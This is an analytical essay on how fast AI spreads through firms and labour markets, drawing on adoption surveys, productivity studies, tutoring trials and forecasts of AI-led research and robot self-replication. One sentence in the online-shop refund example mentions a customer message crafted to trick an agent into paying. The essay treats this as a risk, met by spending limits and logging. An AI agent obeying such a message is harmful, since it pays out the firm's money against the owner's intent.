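Better models also help when a person and an AI work together throughout a task. In a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random, to speed up a program for training models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. At $100 an hour, that would save $360 of labour, far more than most changes in token prices could. However, the pilot covered only one task, whose results are easy to measure.

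As success rates rise, checking becomes the largest remaining cost. At 95% in the $200 example, it accounts for $40 of the $55 total. A firm can stop checking once the expected damage from errors is smaller than the cost of catching and fixing them, which happens when

(1 − p)(L − h) < k

If an undetected error costs $2,000, the firm should keep checking until the model succeeds about 97.8% of the time. If an error costs $100,000, as a mistake in a contract might, the threshold rises to more than 99.9%. Firms may therefore stop checking marketing copy long before they stop checking contracts, even if the same model writes both.

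## AI adoption in firms and its effects on work so far

The share of firms that use AI is rising quickly, but most of those firms use it for only a few kinds of work. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Eurostat figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) put the share at 8.1% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024 for enterprises with at least 10 employees.

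Several countries have since published results for 2026. In Germany, 37% of enterprises use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points to 55%. Latvia's share rose from 12.2% to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). These are relative increases of 42–52% in a year. If the share grew at the same rate across the EU, 28–30% of its enterprises would be using AI in 2026.

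National averages mostly reflect small firms, because most firms are small. In Latvia 62.9% of large firms use AI, compared with 15.3% of small ones. Adoption also varies by industry. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than 60% of information and communication companies in the EU used AI in 2025, while the rate was generally below 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants.

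Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

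In October 2026 the wording changed again because of an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new wording found 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have confused few respondents.

American firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, described in TechInformed (2026), compares firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

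### Any use and depth of use

Other sources give much higher adoption rates than the Census Bureau, mainly because they count different firms and define adoption differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with McKinsey's annual survey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by number of employees.

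| Who was counted | What counted as adoption | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | October–November 2026 | 25.0% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Use in a business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals | Use of generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's records | A payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
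| Firms in four countries | Active use, reported by an executive | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Firm size explains a good part of the spread. Without the weighting, the 32% in the second row would be 18%. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Payment records also count a firm with one subscription as an adopter but miss employees who use a free chatbot.

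Firms use AI much less deeply than any of these rates suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist people with their tasks, not to take tasks over. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

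European firms give a similar account. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or related systems to manage staff. Most of them called their use limited and experimental.

### What a firm needs besides the model

An online shop that wants an AI agent to handle refund requests can rent a capable model within minutes, but the model can't do the job until the shop supplies several complementary inputs.

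An AI agent first needs usable data. A shop's written policy may give customers 30 days to return an item, while its clerks have always allowed 45 at Christmas. If nobody has written that exception down, the agent will refuse refunds that the shop wants to give. The sales records may also list the same customer under two spellings.

The agent then needs access to the shop's systems to look up orders and send payments. Older software may offer no safe way for another program to connect. Access also creates a risk that a customer could write a message to trick the agent into paying, so the shop has to limit the agent's spending and record what it does.

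Speeding up one step may achieve little unless a shop changes the steps around it. If a manager takes four days to approve each refund, an AI agent that prepares the case in ten seconds instead of ten minutes shortens the customer's wait of about four days by only about ten minutes. The shop could let the agent pay refunds below $50 and send the manager only the larger ones. That would change the manager's job, and someone would have to decide how many wrong payments the shop will tolerate.

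Someone also has to check the agent's decisions, and the clerks who used to make them are the best people to do it. Clerks learn the unusual cases by handling ordinary ones. A shop that stops hiring beginners may save money for several years and then run short of people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

Finally, the shop needs to know who pays for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability law that explicitly covers software, including AI. Clearer rules can make a cautious firm more willing to use AI, even if they increase its potential liability, because the firm can then buy insurance or negotiate with its supplier.

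The EU's business survey gives some idea of which inputs are missing. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the reasons that companies with 50–249 employees gave in 2025 for not using AI.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% |
| Concerns about privacy and data protection | 8.0% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% |
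| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% |
| Cost | 5.7% |
| AI is not useful to the business | 2.1% |

Cost ranks well below lack of expertise, as one would expect if the price of the model were a small part of the expense. But a firm that lacks expertise could pay to hire it, so the two answers overlap. The survey collected reasons only from firms that had considered using AI, so the table leaves out any firm that never thought AI relevant. The last row therefore does not support Markeviciute's reading that most companies see AI as potentially useful.

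### The productivity J-curve

Preparations like the shop's can make a useful technology look like a failure at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that cleans up its data, trains its staff and rewrites its procedures is building assets that it will use for years. National accounts record the cost of this work but mostly leave out the assets.

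Let Y be the output that statisticians measure and F the combined quantity of inputs. K is ordinary capital such as machines, and L is labour. I is the value of the hidden assets a firm builds this year, and U is the stock of them it has built up so far. Then

measured productivity = Y / F(K, L)

true productivity = (Y + I) / F(K, L, U)

In the early years, the firm adds a lot to its stock of hidden assets but uses little of it, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the firm uses a large stock while adding relatively little to it, and measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

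Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm moves ten of them to preparing for AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the firm has also built assets that cost it about $1 million in lost output. The next year the ten return to their usual work, and the firm produces $11 million of goods. Measured output per worker rises by 22%, but some of that is the return on the previous year's investment.

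Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to American investment in computers and software. They estimated that counting the hidden assets would raise the level of productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

The theory is easy to misuse, because productivity would also fall if the technology didn't work. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to follow adopters long enough to see whether they recover. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for American factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using detailed Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021.

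In a simple comparison, adopting AI was associated with a fall in productivity of 1.33 percentage points. But factories that choose AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their productivity. When McElheran and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated short-run loss grew to about 60 points. The correction relies on factories that some outside influence pushed towards AI, so its result may not apply to the rest. A loss that large is unlikely to be typical, so the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its size.

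Factories in the study that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that disruption to their core production contributed to the losses. Older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets.

Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, which is the upward part of the J-curve. However, this holds only for factories that survived, so the comparison leaves out any that AI helped put out of business. The data also end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they concern industrial uses of AI, which can disrupt a production line much more than a chatbot disrupts office work.

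More recent evidence on productivity is mostly correlational. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that American firms that used AI more broadly performed better commercially. These correlations may simply reflect well-run firms adopting AI sooner.

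Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. That is plausible if most firms had not yet changed how they worked. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities have tested AI tutors in randomised trials, which give stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparing adopters with non-adopters. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

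In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led sessions. Google DeepMind reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger pupils gained most. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

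*One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Low, covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used online lessons from Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. Lessons with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to the gains from lessons without one, and pupils seldom used the tutor.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

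The Tennessee result shows why offering a tool is different from getting people to use it. If a share u of students use a tutor and gain e on average, and the others are unaffected, the average gain among everyone offered it is

u × e

If only a tenth of pupils used a tutor that raised scores by 0.26, the average would rise by 0.026, which most trials are too small to detect. In Sierra Leone the teacher led the sessions, so pupils had less opportunity to ignore the tutor. But low use can't explain the university result, because an unused tutor would have left grades unchanged. Students may have used the tutor for work they would have learned more from doing themselves, or instructors may have changed how they taught.

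The trials cannot establish that AI tutors work when a teacher directs their use and fail otherwise, because they also differed in country, age, subject, software and how they measured learning. The tutor that succeeded is also a Google product. A better test would give the same tutor to similar classes and randomly choose which ones used it under a teacher's direction. Even that would not show how well the result carried over to a workplace, where people usually aim to finish a task rather than learn from it.

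### Jobs, hours and pay

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official employment records and compared changes in pay and hours between users and non-users, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers did not.

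By 2024, neither earnings nor hours had measurably changed in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, and little of that gain led to higher pay. A later version of the study also ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption.

American payroll data gave a more worrying result for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that the firm's growth or decline would affect both.

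Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. In a November 2025 update, the fall was 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Other causes could explain part of the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The comparison within firms controls for shocks that affect a whole company, but not for shocks that affect its software team more than its sales team. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

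The Danish and American results can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American study counted how many young people had jobs. When a graduate fails to get a first job, no employee's pay falls. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more.

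A large effect on young workers can be a small effect on their occupation as a whole. Suppose 80 of an occupation's 1,000 workers are aged 22 to 25. If AI eliminates 16% of the young workers' jobs, about 13 jobs disappear, or 1.3% of the total, which a study of the whole occupation could easily miss.

Surveys of employers are even less likely to detect it. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms reported that AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months and 2.0% that it had reduced it, according to Tabarrok. The other 95.7% reported no change, as would a firm that had hired an experienced engineer instead of a graduate. These figures also count firms, not jobs, so a firm that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as a firm that cut one.

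The effects may grow as firms use AI more deeply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it. After accounting for those two factors, it found no significant difference based on the number of tasks workers used AI for. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

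Companies attributed 208,000 American layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month. The count could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI than admit to weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out people companies didn't hire because of AI and layoffs AI caused but companies explained in other ways. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data-centre construction has raised employment by 319,000 above the earlier trend.

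### Why software moved first

AI already does a large share of the work in some software companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line.

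Before the models arrived, software companies already had most of the complementary inputs that the online shop lacked. Programmers keep their code as text in shared repositories, along with a record of every change and often the reason for it. An agent can read all of this and can edit and run the code with the same commands a programmer uses. Good teams also have automated tests, so an agent can find and fix many of its own mistakes before a person looks at the result.

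Software teams also had a way of working that suited AI. Many companies already required a colleague to review a programmer's code before it was added to a product, and the same procedure works when an agent writes the code. If an error gets through, the team can usually restore the previous version within minutes, whereas a bank that sends money to the wrong person may never get it back. Engineers at an AI company are also unusually well placed to adapt the tools to their own work.

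The amount of code is a poor measure of output. An agent can write long programs that do little, and reviewers may struggle to keep up. Engineers also spend much of their time choosing what to build and judging whether it works. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also has more reason than most companies to use Claude everywhere, because it sells Claude.

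Even in software, early models did not always save time. In a randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers were unwilling to do tasks without AI. This made the results hard to interpret, but it suggests that these programmers had come to value AI.

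Other companies are adopting coding agents more gradually. About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations were scaling up these agents, as did 31% of those at larger enterprises (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with such tools.

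## How far AI resembles 3D printing

The case for expecting AI to follow the path of 3D printing is a short argument:

1. 3D printing changed manufacturing much less than its falling prices led people to expect. Finished parts stayed expensive, many needed long testing, established processes kept improving and few goods suited printing.
2. AI faces the same obstacles.
3. AI's effects on production and work will therefore also lag behind its falling price.

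The record supports the first premise, except for products such as hearing-aid shells, where the obstacles were weak. The second is harder to judge because AI faces some of these obstacles but not others. Even if both are true, we can't infer from them how long the lag will be. Printed hearing-aid shells took about 15 years to go from first trials to general use, while electric motors took about 40 years to supply half of factory power.

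### The case for a slow spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, the decision to adopt them, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that follow. A better model speeds up only the first of these steps. Each later step has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in what AI can do need not cause a sudden rise in economic output.

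AI adoption is most limited where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistical methods, although far more powerful ones existed.

A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help give an early warning. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such a tool on their own patients first, much as an aircraft maker tests a printed bracket.

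AI also learns more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Offices face a milder version of this problem. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately at each firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share.

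In a reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but many of them may never use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

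That example also counts against them, because they report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change to the product quickly removed a barrier that had lasted for months. The example is good evidence that people can have access to a tool without using it, but weaker evidence that habits always take years to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give an example from medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, so they don't treat the bottleneck as permanent.

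Some evidence from daily life supports the view that AI will spread slowly. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution it has begun could take a century. He argues that most people have received no tangible new goods from AI, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions.

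### What software changes

A better AI model can reach every customer on the day of its release, whereas a better 3D printer has to be built, shipped and installed before it helps a factory. Customers also rent AI by the month or the token, so they have little reason to wait for next year's model. A firm that bought a $400,000 printer just before a faster one came out could not easily replace it, but a firm that rents a model can switch to a better one and keep much of the work it did to connect the old one.

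Programmers have taken advantage of this. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it. That is far heavier use than most firms report, but these users chose the tool for work that suits it.

Frequent updates are less useful where errors have serious consequences. A hospital that has tested one version of a model can't assume that the next will behave the same way, so it has to test again or keep the old one. Aircraft makers have the same problem when they change printers. Updating a model therefore avoids the cost of delivering new machines, but the new version still has to be qualified.

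AI also suits a much wider range of work than 3D printing does. At recent costs, 3D printing suits perhaps 0.2–1.4% of manufacturing by value. A machine that prints nylon shells can't print a titanium bracket, whereas one language model can write code, translate a contract and answer customers. Improving the model for one use often helps with the others. The limit on AI adoption is therefore much higher, and it rises as models gain new abilities.

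The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute is only about whether AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can. He suggests that developers could achieve this by paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training a model on the recordings. This might work for many tasks that AI still does badly. But a model might be able to do every task in a hospital long before any hospital was allowed to let it, so ability can't be the only point in dispute.

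### Can AI do its own preparation?

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that AI can supply some of its own complementary inputs. 3D printing needed scarce specialists to design the parts, write their test plans and persuade regulators to accept them, and cheaper printers did not make these specialists less scarce.

An online shop that wants AI to handle refunds is in a better position, because AI can help with the preparation. An agent could search past refunds and discover that clerks have always given customers extra time for returns at Christmas. It could also write the software that connects it to the sales records and build tests from old cases. Each new model would do this work better, so the cost of preparing for AI would fall along with the cost of using it.

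People would still have to decide what the agent may do and learn their own new jobs. A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose preparing for AI takes the shop 100 days: 80 for software and testing, and 20 for decisions and training. If AI makes the software and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the largest possible gain is fivefold. That would still matter a great deal. If every firm achieved it, and preparation were the main cause of delay, a change that would have taken 20 years could take four.

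Early evidence suggests that people still limit how fast AI can be put to use, even at AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company. OpenAI employs engineers to help customers use its models, and in 2025 some were working with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. This suggests that customers can't yet rely on the models to set themselves up. But these examples don't show how fast the need for human help is shrinking, which matters more for a forecast.

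### AI research done by AI

If AI could also do the research that improves AI, its abilities might grow much faster than those of any earlier technology, though the speed-up would depend on how much of the work still needed people.

Suppose AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did nine tenths of it, the research would go ten times as fast, so automating the last parts would add the most speed. Any time people spent supervising the AI would reduce both gains.

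Models have improved quickly at parts of research that are easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce the results of a published paper by rerunning its analysis. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had nearly solved the test. Models are also getting better at choosing what to do next. At difficult points in real research projects, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

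More research may not bring much more progress, either. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the last decade. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This might not apply to AI agents, because a company could assign some of them to unfashionable ideas.

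Agents have also struggled with research that has no easily checked answer. When Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That gap may not last, since over the past two years models have repeatedly passed tests soon after failing them.

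Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would overturn their argument, because the obstacles to using it lie outside the model. For example, a better model can't make a ten-year health study finish in one year. But in a footnote to their reply, they concede that if AI does learn to improve itself, "it is more likely that we're wrong". In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise argued that the framework holds unless a future discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's later effects very different from its earlier ones. The history of 3D printing offers little guidance on that possibility.

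### Robots in factories

AI resembles 3D printing most closely in physical production, because someone has to build, install and repair every robot. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate physical work later than office work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. By their count, makers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. But they cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, at least twice as fast as the bank had forecast.

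A cheap robot also has to be reliable, and how reliable depends on what happens after a failure. If a robot packed one part a minute and succeeded 95% of the time, it would fail about three times an hour. That may be acceptable if a worker looking after several robots can pick up a dropped part, but it would be a serious problem if each failure stopped the line. Longer jobs are harder, because a robot that had the same success rate at each step and couldn't correct its mistakes would complete a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

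theahura doesn't expect physical work to hold out against AI, because so much of the world's capital is going into robotics and major advances keep coming. Heavy investment doesn't guarantee demand, though, as the leading makers of 3D printers found in 2015.

A factory adopting a humanoid robot still has to buy it, make the area around it safe and keep it running. The factory may already own a cheaper machine for the job. A humanoid that packs assorted parts competes with a worker, but at welding car bodies it would compete with the fixed robots that car makers have used for decades.

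### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar think robots could eventually overcome these limits by building more robots. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over all physical work, including building robot factories. Finally, atomic-scale machines build anything physically possible.

They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a gain of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs, then round down. This looks too high for work limited by machines. The steel blower's printer needs almost 50 hours for a full build, and even a perfectly directed operator can't make the laser melt metal faster.

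For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar ask how quickly a stock of robots and factories could double. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment they own. If they put all that value into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

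Their other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But a growing robot industry would soon need new factories, which take time to build, so they lengthen the estimate before allowing for cheaper labour. Their final estimate is about a year in most of the paper and "a few years" in an appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

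Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes T years, and the doubling time halves after every n doublings, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, approaches a limit:

nT + nT/2 + nT/4 + … = 2nT

The limit is six years with T = 1 and n = 3, and 30 years with T = 3 and n = 5. Constraints on energy and materials would stop the growth before then, but the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on T and n, which nobody has measured for self-replicating robots.

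This argument uses the experience curve, and a value of n = 3 is equivalent to a learning rate of about 21%. It partly avoids the circular reasoning of similar forecasts for 3D printing, because robots would make more robots, so higher output would directly increase production capacity. But the robots' owners would keep doubling the stock only if they had profitable work for the robots or a government willing to pay.

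### Machines, materials and qualification

In 2005 the engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project to develop a self-replicating 3D printer, which would make many of its own plastic parts. The project helped to create the market for cheap hobby machines, but each copy still needed motors, electronics and metal rods from elsewhere, and a person to assemble it. A robot industry that could make 90% of its components would likewise be held back by the other 10% unless their supply grew just as fast.

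Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could slow if some kind of factory or machine gets cheaper more slowly than robots do and nothing can replace it. For the steel blower, setting up the printer and finishing the part account for about €15 of the €57 cost, so robots that did this work for free would save only 27%. To lower the rest, robots would also have to make printers, powder and electricity more cheaply, which means automating several other industries first.

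They worry less about materials. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes and better ways to mine. That is a fair reading of the past, but those adjustments often took decades. If the stock of robots doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, which is roughly how long it can take to open one mine. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, returns to the limits that natural resources place on growth.

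Qualification would slow some products much more than others. The LEAP fuel nozzle took at least four years to go from the first printed examples to airline service. A robot stock that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold in four years. But a factory doesn't need an aviation regulator's approval for parts that go into its own robots, so the robot industry could grow quickly while aircraft and medical implants changed slowly. Companies could also use robots to test more samples at once, though that wouldn't shorten tests that have to run for a long time.

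### Rival machines and rival workers

3D printing competes mainly with machines that firms have already paid for, so a firm saves little by retiring one. AI more often competes with workers, and an employer who replaces a worker saves the whole wage. AI can therefore displace the established method on cost more easily than 3D printing can.

But workers can adapt in ways that moulds can't. They can accept lower pay, although this may protect them less than it seems to, because a general fall in wages also makes AI cheaper to supervise. In the $200 task from the earlier example, an AI attempt costs $5 and a person charges $40 to check it, so trying AI first saves money if it succeeds more than 22.5% of the time. If the worker's price falls to $150, the threshold rises to 30%. If the checker's pay also falls by a quarter, the threshold is only 23.3%.

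Workers can also use AI themselves. An accountant can gain from it much as a moulding plant could gain from 3D printing by buying printed moulds. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in most fields AI alone won't be much more capable than people who use it. They accept that chess is an exception, because a human partner can now hardly improve on the machine's moves. If many kinds of work turn out to be like chess, employers will have less reason to keep a person involved.

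Jobs can also change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their trucks, secure loads, talk to customers and do paperwork. If a truck drove itself on the motorway, someone would still have to do much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. AI could then take over many tasks quickly while employment changed slowly.

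The comparison with past technologies is weakest on whether displaced workers can move to other work. A factory worker displaced by a machine could take an office job that the machine couldn't do. A model that gains new abilities every few months may learn a new task before the worker does, and theahura sees no reason why it couldn't also manage other AI systems. The fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI suggests that some workers are already having trouble adjusting, even though average pay and hours have changed little.

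### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to keep improving, and they say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. Their critics can accept that AI's early effects are gradual. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will later behave like past technologies. The mathematics of adoption supports this objection, because the early part of an S-curve is very little help in predicting where adoption will level off.

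Current adoption figures therefore can't decide the matter alone. The table lists five points on which the two sides do expect different things.

| Point of dispute | If AI spreads slowly | If AI spreads quickly | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a firm for AI | People do most of the work, one firm at a time | Agents do most of it | Staff hours needed to set up similar systems with successive models |
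| Work with costly errors | Testing and liability delay use for many years | Reliable systems soon win approval | Time from a successful trial to routine use without a person checking every decision |
| AI research | Human judgement and slow experiments limit progress | AI speeds up its own improvement | Tests on new, unpublished human discoveries |
| New work for people | Workers move to tasks that AI can't do | AI soon learns those tasks too | Displaced workers' jobs and pay several years later |
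| Physical production | Machines, materials and testing set the pace | Robots build the factories that make more robots | How fast the robot stock doubles, and how much human labour each new robot needs |

Evidence on the first point should be available first, because software companies and their customers could start recording these hours now. A fall in the price of setting up a system would not be enough evidence, since suppliers sometimes subsidise new customers. The hours would have to fall at ordinary firms with old software and messy records, as well as at technology companies.

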